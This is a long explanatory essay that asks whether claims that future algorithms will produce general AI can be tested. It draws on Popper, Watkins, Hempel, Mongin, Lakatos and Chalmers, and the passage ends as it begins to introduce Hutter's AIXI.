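# Can forecasts that future algorithms will produce general AI be tested?

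## What an appeal to future algorithms is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether machines will one day do all of it. People who expect this often make an appeal to future algorithms. They admit that present systems fall short but argue that an algorithm nobody has invented yet will make up the difference.

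The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made one of the best-known appeals of this kind. He expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029, and he rests the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that the time between major innovations keeps shrinking. Erik Larson (2021), in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a computer scientist and one of Kurzweil's critics, remarks that even Kurzweil would not deny that some new concept still stands between present systems and that goal. Somebody has to come up with it. Kurzweil is therefore making four claims:

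1. A suitable algorithm is possible.
2. Someone will find it.
3. They will find it by 2029.
4. It will close a named gap, in this case the whole distance between computers and people.

Even if a suitable algorithm exists, researchers might never find it, or might not find it until 2090. They could also find a striking new algorithm well before 2029 that does much less than Kurzweil hoped.

Critics also appeal to future algorithms. In FARSIGHT's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson reasons that nature has produced general intelligence, so people should eventually be able to do the same, although something is missing for now. He identifies the missing thing as a way of handling novelty but gives no date. His appeal is more modest than Kurzweil's and therefore harder to refute, since no result in any particular year would count against it.

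### The terms

An algorithm is a step-by step set of instructions. Robert Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, gives the example of a recipe for German chocolate cake, where the ingredients are the input and the cake is the output. Some steps may involve chance, like rolling the dice in Monopoly. Programmers of today's AI systems usually write a learning procedure rather than the steps of the task itself. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's answers fit a body of examples. So a "future algorithm" might be a better learning procedure, a new design for the system that learns, or something that doesn't closely resemble any present method.

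General AI, or AGI, means a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do. Writers define that range differently. In the FARSIGHT interview, Larson proposes one test in which a machine converses with real understanding and another in which a robot or a car navigates changing surroundings, such as a rural road. A machine could pass the first test and fail the second. In a review for The Wire Science, *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability*, Viraj Kulkarni faults Larson for comparing human and machine intelligence without defining intelligence. Without an agreed definition, two people could examine the same machine at the end of 2029 and disagree about whether Kurzweil's forecast had come true.

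A gap is something people can do and present systems can't, measured against a stated standard. Larson's interviewer at FARSIGHT suggests to him that a chess master who takes up shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, would adapt quickly, whereas a chess program would have to learn shogi from scratch. This difference would count as a gap only if someone set a standard, by specifying how many practice games the program gets and how well it must then play, and checked that present programs fail to meet it.

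A forecast is a statement about what will happen, preferably with a date and a probability. A capability forecast also names a score or a task, for example, "by the end of 2028, a program that has learned only chess will beat an average club player at shogi after a hundred practice games". Anyone could check this by having such a program play shogi against an average club player after the practice games. "Machines will one day handle novelty as people do" concerns the same ability, but it gives no date after which it could be judged false.

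### Software of the gaps

The objection that gave this subject its name comes from Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University who has worked on neural networks for over thirty years. In the first chapter of his book, he describes enthusiasts who concede that AI cannot yet reproduce every human trait but insist that it soon will. He writes that they are appealing to the "Software of the Gaps", a secular version of the God of the gaps. He took up the same theme in the Mind Matters podcast *The Unexpected and the Myth of Creative Computers*, whose show notes list a segment of about a minute and a half titled "The Algorithm-of-the-Gaps".

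Theologians themselves use the name "God of the gaps" for a bad argument about nature, in which someone points to a thing that science cannot explain, such as the origin of life, and concludes that God must have brought it about directly. The Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond complained of this habit in the 1890s. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor, made a similar complaint from prison in 1944. He worried that a God who fills the holes in human knowledge has to retreat whenever knowledge advances. A simpler fault is that not knowing the cause of something is no evidence for any particular cause.

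In his book, Marks compares this appeal to the God-of-the-gaps argument but does not develop the comparison. When no existing program can do something, an enthusiast says that a future one will. If the next generation of programs fails, the enthusiast can point to the generation after that. Like God in the older argument, the unwritten program accounts for whatever is left over, and nobody can inspect it.

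The comparison with the God of the gaps is imperfect, because that argument weakens when science explains something new, whereas the appeal to future algorithms gets stronger when software does something new. Marks himself says that AI has largely replaced travel agents, tollbooth attendants and mapmakers. A person who extrapolates from such cases has at least some evidence, of a kind the theological argument never had. It is less clear how far that evidence extends, since the tasks that machines took over first may have been the easy ones.

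Marks also argues against something narrower than general AI. His main examples are experiences, such as the taste of a lemon and the pain he felt when a physician set his broken wrist. He writes of machines and human attributes, "Impersonate, perhaps. But experience, no." Someone who forecasts only what machines will do can accept all of this without giving up the forecast. But in the same chapter Marks also denies that AI will ever replace attorneys, physicians, military strategists or design engineers. This claim is about work, so it would be false if a machine did the work.

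Marks also has a position to defend. He directs a center at the Discovery Institute, a Seattle organization best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designing mind. The institute's press published his book, and the center describes its mission as presenting AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Scientists have often accused advocates of intelligent design of relying on a God of the gaps, so Marks is making a familiar charge against other people. The charge could still be fair. But besides thinking that the promise of future software is unproven, Marks holds that some human traits are not computable, meaning that no algorithm could produce them, and he needs a separate argument for that.

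### Promissory materialism

The complaint predates Marks. In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles criticized what Popper called "promissory materialism". Materialists hold that the mind is nothing over and above the physical brain. Promissory materialists admit that nobody can yet explain thoughts and feelings in terms of brain processes, but promise that brain research will do so in time. Popper objected that this was a prophecy about the results of future research, and that the people who made it did not try to support it with research already done. Like Marks, Popper and Eccles were not neutral, since they held that mind and brain are distinct and act on each other.

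Their charge applies only partly to general AI. A promissory materialist promises an explanation, and philosophers can argue for a long time about whether it is good enough. Someone who appeals to future algorithms promises a machine, which other people can test on tasks even if nobody understands why it works. Popper's objection is therefore strongest against a person who says only that the algorithm will be found some day, and much weaker against one who names a task and a year.

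### Larson's charge of inevitability

The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book, identifies two ideas at the birth of AI research: that people can in principle describe every part of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to reproduce it, and that truly intelligent machines are inevitable, with only the date uncertain. Larson does not dispute the first idea. He calls the future of AI a scientific unknown, and the "myth" of his title is the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the path to it. He writes that no algorithm for general intelligence exists and that finding one will probably take a major scientific breakthrough that nobody can describe. In his last chapter, *The End of Science?*, he places the burden of proof on those who say human-level AI is coming and rejects "we're getting there" as an argument.

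Larson also made a remark about missed dates that readers may find online without his name. If the predicted year turns out wrong, he writes in his third chapter, "another one can be forecast, a few decades into the future". Goodreads' *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence Quotes* adds bracketed words that are not in the book, so that the remark appears to be about the story of "technical progress accelerating indefinitely". Larson is writing about people he calls evolutionary technologists, among them Kurzweil and the *Wired* cofounder Kevin Kelly, who think that technology evolves into true AI much as life evolved, without anyone having to design it. He concludes that their story is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could contradict it.

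Larson is right about the story, but his remark conflates a dated forecast with the undated belief behind it. A forecast for 2029 can be falsified, as he concedes when he imagines the predicted year proving false. A forecaster who misses the date was wrong about it, but he can still hold the undated belief. That belief has the form of a bare statement that something exists, and Popper held that such statements cannot be refuted.

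Vague wording can also save a forecast from failure, even if its date stays the same. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examines Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the prediction failed. If "disappear" means that computers shrink into phones and other devices, it had already come true when he spoke about it in 2005, so it hardly counts as a prediction. The article concludes that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable.

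Larson's charge applies only to people who say that general AI *must* come, and many forecasters make a weaker claim. Someone who gives general AI a 60 percent chance by a certain year has not called it inevitable. They still need to give a reason for the number, but objecting that they haven't shown general AI has to happen doesn't answer their forecast.

### Promises that science kept

An obvious answer to Marks, Popper and Larson is that scientists often make promises and keep some of them. Larson himself raises the standard example. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to UnHerd, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, in which a particle splits an atom, releasing more particles that split more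 atoms.

Szilard did not know which element would do this. The physicist Edward Teller recalls in an interview with Web of Stories that Szilard first settled on beryllium, because imprecise measurements made one of its neutrons appear unbound. Szilard tried it and it did not work. After scientists discovered that uranium atoms split, the question narrowed to whether each split released more neutrons than the one it used up. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that Enrico Fermi thought this a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10 percent. Experiments in 1939 found the extra neutrons, and Fermi's reactor, the first ever built, ran in December 1942.

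When beryllium failed, Szilard dropped it but kept the general idea, which is roughly what Larson accuses the futurists of doing. Larson answers that the chain reaction grew out of theories physicists could test, whereas nobody can test the theory that mind evolves out of technology. The details of the case support him. Szilard could specify what a suitable element had to do in terms of the neutrons it absorbed and emitted, and a laboratory could check any one element. He had only about ninety elements to try, so he could in principle have run out of candidates and had to give up, but there is no such limit on the number of algorithms. Fermi's doubt could also be tested. He put the idea's chance at 10 percent, and an experiment then settled the matter.

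People remember Szilard because he was right. Larson mentions that some of the best minds of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries pursued perpetual motion until thermodynamics showed it was impossible. They too could have said that someone would find the mechanism. In *Robert Marks* (2026), a page from the systems and cybernetics branch of the engineering society IEEE (IEEE SMC), Marks compares the hope of machine creativity and understanding to the hopes of building a perpetual motion machine and of trisecting any angle with compass and straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that the trisection is impossible, and well-tested physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but whether Marks has anything comparable for creativity is disputed.

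AI has its own example in machine translation. Researchers in the 1950s promised high-quality automatic translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, once an enthusiast, came to think that a computer would need a person's knowledge of the world even to recognize that the pen in "the box is in the pen" is an enclosure, not a writing instrument. He called the idea of supplying that knowledge "utterly chimerical", and funding dried up in the 1960s. Decades later, as Larson recounts, a group at IBM produced usable translations by treating translation as recovering a message from a noisy signal, using statistics from large collections of translated text. An algorithm that nobody had in 1960 had closed a good part of the gap between what researchers had promised and what computers could do.

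Larson concludes instead that translation was a much simpler problem than it had seemed. He may be right, but if every problem that machines solve is judged afterwards to have been easy, no success can ever count in favour of the appeal to future algorithms. Sceptics could then avoid refutation as easily as futurists who postpone their predicted dates.

What did Szilard's promise have that "someone will find the algorithm" lacks, and can a forecaster of general AI supply it? The answer depends on which forms of the claim an observation could contradict, whether there is good reason to think that a suitable algorithm exists, and whether anyone can predict when a discovery will happen without already having made it. It also depends on the evidence. Researchers have measured how fast algorithms improve, but only for algorithms that somebody has found. Critics have named ingredients that present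 systems are supposed to lack, and some of those claims are old enough to check. Forecasters have left a record of hits and misses, both on general AI and on narrower tasks. If the narrower forecasts have done better, how much of an appeal to future algorithms could its author rewrite as narrower forecasts, and would the author still want to defend what was left?

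## The logical form of the claim and what could refute it

Larson calls the futurists' story unfalsifiable, and whether he is right depends on which of several claims they are making. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability in 1934 as the mark of a scientific statement. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it. Popper did not count unfalsifiable statements as science, but he thought that some of them could be true and that people could argue about them sensibly.

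Popper was arguing against philosophers who judged whether a statement was scientific by asking whether an observation could verify it. One of his objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, was that this test counts "unicorns exist" as scientific. A single unicorn would verify the statement, but no search could refute it, since there might always be a unicorn somewhere else. Philosophers call this a purely existential statement because it asserts that something exists without limiting where or when. "There is an algorithm for general intelligence" has the same form.

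### Five versions of the claim

Logicians write ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Here *a* stands for an algorithm and *t* for a task that people can do. D(*a*, *t*) means that *a* does *t* to a stated standard, G(*a*) means that *a* is generally intelligent when it runs, and R(*a*, *T*) means that someone has run *a* by the end of year *T*.

| Claim | In symbols | What would verify it | What would refute it |
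|---|---|---|---|
| There is an algorithm that yields general intelligence | ∃*a* G(*a*) | One such program | No observation |
| For every human ability there is an algorithm | ∀*t* ∃*a* D(*a*, *t*) | A working program for each task, if the list of tasks is finite | No observation |
| There is one algorithm for all abilities | ∃*a* ∀*t* D(*a*, *t*) | One program that does every task, if the list is finite | No observation |
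| Such an algorithm will run by year *T* | ∃*a* (G(*a*) ∧ R(*a*, *T*)) | One such program before the deadline | The deadline passing without one |
| No algorithm will ever do it | ¬∃*a* G(*a*) | No observation | One such program |

If general intelligence means only having every human ability, "there is an algorithm that yields general intelligence" and "there is one algorithm for all abilities" are the same claim. The claims differ if general intelligence also requires something else, such as understanding, because a machine might then do every task and still not be generally intelligent.

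Mathematicians might refute forecasts that future algorithms will produce general AI by proving that no algorithm can do some task, or physicists might do so by establishing a law that forbids it. But nobody can refute these forecasts just by observing that programs fail.

### Popper's Devil

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper invented an existential statement to show how little it takes for a statement to be verifiable. His example was that there is a finite sequence of Latin elegiac couplets that makes the Devil appear at once if someone pronounces it in the right manner at a certain time and place. He described the Devil as a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof so that the terms would not be vague.

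Anyone who recited the verses and saw the Devil would have verified the statement. But if a scholar recited a million different sequences and nothing happened, this would not refute it, because there are always longer sequences to try, and the scholar may have mispronounced the right one or stood in the wrong place. Some of Popper's friends told him that the statement was empirical but false. He agreed that it was false but asked how they could know this, since no observation could show it. He added that on their own theories of probability the statement would be nearly certain, because in a large enough universe almost any existential statement is true somewhere.

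The claim about general AI has the same form, with a program in place of the verses: "some finite program, when someone runs it, is generally intelligent". One success would verify this statement, but no finite number of failures could refute it, because programs can be any length and infinitely many would remain untried. The phrase "when someone runs it" also provides a similar escape clause. It usually means "with enough memory, data and time", so a researcher whose program fails can say that it was the right program on too small a computer. Popper's statement is easier to verify in one respect, because most people would recognize a cloven hoof but they disagree about what counts as general intelligence.

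The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), used a mermaid to explain why the missing limits matter. If a mermaid is in a certain stretch of sea, a person who searches all of it will find her with probability 1, and a person who searches only a random tenth of it will find her with probability 0.1. For a search of fixed size, the chance falls as the sea gets larger. If the sea has no boundary, the statement that she exists gives the searcher no reason to expect anything.

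Limiting the length of the programs would make their number finite. The claim "Some program of at most a million bits passes this test within a year on this computer" is refutable in principle, because each of those programs could be run for a year. But the number of such programs has more than 300,000 digits. If researchers tried a trillion of them at random and all failed, they would learn almost nothing about the rest.

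### Where the comparison breaks down

Popper thought some irrefutable statements were more believable than others. In the same book he considered the claim that some Latin formula cures every disease, and rejected it because everything known about diseases counts against it. He also denied that being irrefutable counts in a statement's favour, observing that determinism and its denial are both irrefutable but cannot both be true.

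The claim about programs does much better than the one about Latin verses when judged this way. No known evidence connects reciting poetry with the arrival of horned creatures, and no couplet has ever had even part of that effect. But human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, and programs already do many things that once took a person. People disagree about how far these facts support the existence of a suitable algorithm, but advocates can offer them as evidence and critics can challenge them.

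Popper also qualified his view of existential statements in a footnote to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, quoted on Philosophy Stack Exchange. He said that an isolated existential statement is never falsifiable, but that one may make a wider theory more testable when it is part of that theory. Watkins reports that Popper searched the history of science for purely existential hypotheses that stood alone and found only ones that were part of larger testable theories, such as "there exists an element of the atomic number 72".

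"There is an algorithm for general intelligence" could gain testable content if it belonged to a theory that implied which tasks such an algorithm would master first, or how much computation each would need. The claim alone implies neither. The search for hafnium shows how a theory can make an existence claim testable. Chemists had looked for the element among the rare earths for years without success. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom then implied that it should resemble zirconium instead. In 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy reported finding it in zirconium ore. If the ore had contained no new element, that would have counted against Bohr's theory.

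### Haunted universes

Watkins argued, against the logical empiricists, that some influential doctrines are neither analytic nor empirical. An analytic statement is true or false because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried". A statement is empirical if its being true or false would make some observable difference. The logical empiricists held that every true-or-false statement is one or the other.

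Watkins began with the claim that a house is haunted. Rustling and a moving shape would give the claim some support, though there are other explanations for them. But a visitor who notices nothing has not refuted it, since ghosts are often invisible. Watkins called doctrines of this kind about the whole world "haunted-universe doctrines". His example was determinism, the view that strict laws fix everything that happens. Every law scientists discover seems to confirm it, and when an event appears to follow no law, the determinist can reply that the law exists but has not been found yet.

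"For every human ability there is an algorithm" is what Watkins called an all-and-some statement, one of the form "for every X there is some Y". A believer can count each newly automated task as a confirmation and attribute each failure to an algorithm that nobody has found. Determinism has the same form, and a determinist can likewise attribute an unexplained event to an undiscovered law.

Some all-and-some statements are testable. Watkins compared "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate". Once the statement about mothers mentions the umbilical cord, it includes directions for finding the mother, and an investigator who traced someone's life back to a test tube would have refuted it. The statement about soul-mates includes no such directions, so it isn't refuted when someone never meets theirs. The claim about algorithms is like the one about soul-mates unless its author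 adds directions, such as a training method and the number of examples it needs.

Watkins thought that haunted-universe doctrines had content. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with every failure to dissolve gold, but it contradicts the hypothesis that gold is insoluble. Likewise, "for every human ability there is an algorithm" contradicts "no algorithm can understand a joke". A researcher who believes the first claim will therefore reject the second and keep looking for an algorithm that understands jokes. This persistence can be useful even if nobody can test the belief.

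Watkins argued that instances alone do not support a statement, and that a statement gains support only by surviving an attempt to refute it. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so if every instance confirmed a statement, a white swan, which is neither black nor a raven, would confirm that all ravens are black. On this view, a new machine that translates or plays Go confirms "there is an algorithm for every ability" only if its failure would have counted against the claim, and believers usually say that it would not have.

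### Hempel's and Mongin's objections

Watkins was attacking the philosopher Carl Hempel's theory of confirmation, and Hempel replied the following year. Watkins had argued that nobody could disconfirm "every substance has a solvent", since a substance that has resisted every liquid so far may dissolve tomorrow. Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, called this a mistake. On his theory, evidence that confirms a statement's negation disconfirms the statement, so if evidence can support a statement, evidence can also count against it. They were partly talking about different things. As Watkins insisted, fifty years of failed research would not contradict the claim that an algorithm for general AI exists, but it might still make the claim less probable.

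Hempel also pointed out that some all-and-some statements become falsifiable when combined with other hypotheses. His example was abstract, but a concrete one is "for every lake there is some animal such that either the lake is calm or the animal is a monster". Together with the hypothesis that no animal is a monster, this implies that every lake is calm. One rough lake would contradict the combination of the two statements, but it would not show which of them was wrong.

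The claim that for every human ability there is an algorithm could be refuted in the same way. Suppose scientists had a well-tested theory implying that no algorithm can reproduce a certain process, and then found that people need that process to do some task. Together, the theory and the finding would refute the claim. Critics such as Marks, who hold that some human traits are not computable, need a theory of this kind, because a list of failed programs would not refute the claim.

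A more surprising exception comes from economics. Mongin's *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) replies to the economist Lawrence Boland, who had used Watkins's argument to claim that nobody can refute the assumption that everyone maximizes something. Mongin stated the assumption more exactly: for every consumer there is a continuous function *V* that gives higher numbers to the things the consumer prefers. There are infinitely many possible functions, so ruling them all out might seem impossible.

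But three choices are enough. Suppose that a consumer strictly prefers tea to coffee, finds coffee at least as good as cocoa, and finds cocoa at least as good as tea. Any suitable function would have to satisfy

*V*(tea) > *V*(coffee) ≥ *V*(cocoa) ≥ *V*(tea),

which makes *V*(tea) greater than itself. No function can do this, so the observer can reject all of them without examining any. Mongin added that, in the opinion of many writers, people's actual choices have already falsified a related theory about choices between lotteries.

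He then limited the exception to cases where "there is" refers to something like a function, which a theorist can name and then treat as part of an ordinary universal law. When it refers to observable things, as in "for every metal there is an acid that dissolves it", Watkins's conclusion still holds.

No finite record of what a person did can rule out every algorithm, because there is always a program that reproduces the record. A programmer could store each situation in it together with the person's response and have the program look up the response. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation this way, using a vast stored table of sensible replies. Nobody could build the table, but it is finite, and a program that consults it is an algorithm.

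If having an ability just means passing a fixed list of questions, the optimists' claim that there is an algorithm for every ability is trivially true. To make a claim worth disputing, an optimist has to limit the size of the program or let the examiner choose new questions after the programmers have finished.

### One algorithm for each task, or one for all

"There is an algorithm for every task" can mean that each task has some algorithm that can do it, or that a single algorithm can do every task. The first claim does not imply the second, just as everybody having a mother does not imply that one woman is everybody's mother. In symbols, ∀*t* ∃*a* D(*a*, *t*) does not imply ∃*a* ∀*t* D(*a*, *t*), where D(*a*, *t*) means that algorithm *a* can do task *t*.

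An example Mongin takes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, shows how much the order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Suppose a theorist claims there is one number *k* such that *y* = *kx* for every observation. If *y* is 2 when *x* is 1, then *k* must be 2, and the theory fails if *y* is 5 when *x* is 2. If the theorist instead claims that for every observation there is some *k* such that *y* = *kx*, then *k* can be 2 for the first observation and 2.5 for the second. No data could refute this claim as long as *x* is not zero, and Mongin calls it absurd as a theory.

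If each task on a finite list has its own algorithm, a programmer can combine those algorithms into one that does every task on the list. For a hundred tasks with a program each, the programmer writes a selector that identifies the task and runs the matching program. The selector needs some way to tell the tasks apart, and the resulting algorithm may still fail at jobs that combine tasks. A hundred tasks make 4,950 pairs, and the programmer would have to add any pair that needs special handling to the list.

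The selector also fails when a task is not on its list. A selector with a chess program and a shogi program can play both games, but it cannot play a game that someone invents tomorrow. The programmer can add a program for that game, but the selector will still fail at the next new one. People can learn new games without anyone adding a program for each, and most writers on general AI have this ability in mind.

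Even if there is an algorithm for every task, it does not follow that one algorithm can do them all. Computer science has a proven counterexample. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Take any particular program and let the task be to say correctly whether it will stop. There is an algorithm for each such task, because either the one that just prints "yes" or the one that just prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. But it follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program. This does not show that general AI is impossible, since as far as anyone knows people cannot give the right answer for every program either.

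Optimists therefore need better evidence than a growing collection of programs, and they usually point to a procedure that can learn new tasks without being programmed for each one. Such procedures produced the large language models behind today's chatbots, which do many tasks that their developers never listed. These models are better evidence for a single general algorithm than a chess program is, although doing many unlisted tasks does not show that they can do all of them.

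Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Even if every program fails at something, there may be no single thing at which they all fail, because one program may fail at jokes and another at driving. To refute "for every ability there is an algorithm", a sceptic has to show that at least one ability is beyond every algorithm.

### What a deadline changes

Watkins described a man who searches for a cure for an incurable disease and repeatedly fails. If he gives up after three years of hard research, he has in effect tested and refuted the hypothesis that three years of such research would find a cure. If he never gives up, his belief that a cure exists has become an article of faith. But Watkins thought such pig-headedness sometimes does more for science than accepting the lessons of experience.

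A date makes a claim about algorithms refutable, as the three-year limit did for the cure. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could be verified by an earlier success, but it can be refuted only when 2029 is over. A forecast for 2300 has the same logical form, but nobody now alive will see it tested. The forecast also has to specify where to look, because otherwise its author could suppose that a secret laboratory had met the deadline.

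If no suitable algorithm runs by 2029, a forecast that one would is refuted, but the belief that one exists is not, because it could exist without running by then. Suppose someone announces every year that general AI is twenty years away. Each forecast can be refuted, but the habit of making them cannot, because by the time the first one fails the forecaster has made twenty more that nobody can yet test.

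### When postponement counts against a research programme

If a missed deadline does not refute the belief behind it, critics need another way to judge people who keep postponing the date. In a passage from a later paper, discussed on The Philosophy Forum, Watkins wrote that no single criterion could settle the worth of a haunted-universe doctrine. He thought judging such a doctrine was more like judging a man's character than judging whether his acts were legal.

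In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos argued that scientists seldom abandon a central idea because of one failed prediction, and that they are often right not to. He imagined a physicist who keeps Newton's laws even though a planet strays from the path they imply. The physicist first proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it off course. When a new telescope fails to find one, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments.

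Lakatos distinguished a research programme's central idea, which he called the hard core, from a "protective belt" of other assumptions that scientists adjust to save it. He called a programme progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known planet's orbit differed from predictions. He calculated where a planet would have to be to account for Uranus's path, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he proposed another planet, later named Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

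By this standard, a forecaster who predicted general AI by 2029 and then moves the date to 2039 because the problem "turned out to be harder" has a degenerating programme. Suppose another forecaster explains the same miss by a shortage of a particular kind of training data, and correctly predicts that supplying the data will raise scores on a named test by 2031. That forecaster has also postponed general AI, but has learned something from the delay. Sceptics who call each task easy once a machine has done it also have a degenerating programme, because their adjustments predict nothing.

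Lakatos refused to say how long a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating research programme, because some such programmes have recovered. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit can never require anyone to stop, since a person who may wait can always wait a little longer. Even without a time limit, Lakatos's standard lets outsiders compare two programmes at any given moment, which is all a funding agency needs to choose between them.

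### The risk in saying "never"

Between 1922 and 1924, Popper was apprenticed to a Viennese cabinetmaker, Adalbert Pösch. In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls that Pösch had worked for years on models of a perpetual motion machine. Pösch told him, "They say you can't make it, but once it's been made they'll talk different!"

Although Pösch was wrong about physics, his logic was right. One working machine would have refuted everyone who said that such a machine was impossible. Failed models could not refute his own belief, because another failure would not show that the next model would fail. His opponents could accept the risk of being refuted because they had well-tested laws to support them, not just a record of failed models.

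Sceptics who say that no algorithm will ever produce general intelligence take the same risk as Pösch's opponents. A single machine with general intelligence would refute them, and machines have already refuted "never" claims about narrower abilities. By Popper's standard, the sceptics' claim is more scientific than "someone will find the algorithm", though this does not make it more likely to be true. A deadline makes the two sides' claims equally testable, because by the end of 2040 everyone will know whether "by 2040" or "not by 2040" was wrong. Without a deadline, only the arrival of general AI could settle the dispute.

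Even then, a sceptic could say that the machine was not really intelligent. The "never" claim can be refuted only if its author says in advance what performance would count as success. Marks's claim about attorneys and physicians would meet this condition if he specified how much of their work a machine would have to do. His claim about the taste of a lemon does not meet it, because he names no performance to test.

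## Arguments that a suitable algorithm exists

A failed search cannot refute the claim that an algorithm for general intelligence exists, so people need other reasons to accept or reject it. The best-known reasons for accepting it are based on brains and evolution. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out both arguments as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects a conclusion has to say which premise is false. He counts a machine as AI only if it is at least as intelligent as an average human.

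Chalmers himself appealed to future algorithms. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

### Emulating a brain

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough that the simulation behaves roughly as the brain does. Chalmers argues:

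1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is something that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI.

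The argument does not require anyone to understand intelligence. An engineer might copy a brain part by part, just as a technician could copy a radio without knowing why it picks up music.

The second premise rests partly on the claim that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. For quantum systems, this can take an enormous amount of computation. An exact description of 300 interacting particles with two states each can take 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Nobody will simulate a whole brain at that level on an ordinary computer, even though an algorithm for doing so exists. Engineers will be able to run an emulation only if a much coarser description is accurate enough, perhaps one of neurons and the signals between them.

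Experiments on small animals can test the hope that simulating a brain's neurons would reproduce its behavior. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The diagram didn't show how strongly each connection acts, so it wasn't enough to predict what a worm would do. If researchers measured everything they thought relevant and the simulated worm still didn't behave like a worm, this would count against emulation at the level of neurons.

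Some critics deny that any computer could match the brain. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this view using Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought that a human mathematician could see that the statement was true, which no machine following those rules could do. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent. A set of rules that described the mathematician's own thinking would be enormously long, and the mathematician might have no way of knowing whether it was consistent.

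The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computational system, since engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. This reply defends the conclusion that there will be AI, but not the claim that there is an *algorithm* for general intelligence. Defending that claim requires showing that Penrose is wrong about the brain, which Chalmers says he has done elsewhere.

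John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise, arguing that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, reasoning that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain isn't a mechanical system, because something nonphysical acts on it. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence that it affects the brain in ways that nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

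### What evolution found

Chalmers's second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight. Chalmers thinks that people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He also offers a version of the argument in which evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so a critic has to say that evolution had supernatural help or an extraordinary amount of luck.

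Luck is hard to rule out as an explanation for the evolution of human intelligence. If only one planet in a trillion ever produced intelligent life, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, just as people on Earth do. They could therefore infer very little from their existence about how easily evolution produces intelligence.

Other animals provide some independent evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small wormlike creature, yet octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes. Evolution therefore seems to have produced fairly intelligent animals at least twice, although as far as anyone knows it has produced human-level intelligence only once.

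Human intelligence is possible even if it arose by a fluke, because it exists. A fluke would cast doubt only on the second premise, that people can repeat the achievement within centuries. Chalmers mentions that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate. Because evolution produced brains rather than programs, its success also doesn't show that a suitable algorithm exists unless an algorithm can do what a brain does. On this point, the argument needs the same support as the emulation argument.

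### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter approached the question mathematically by defining an ideal agent called AIXI. It does reinforcement learning, which means that it receives observations and numerical rewards and chooses actions. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

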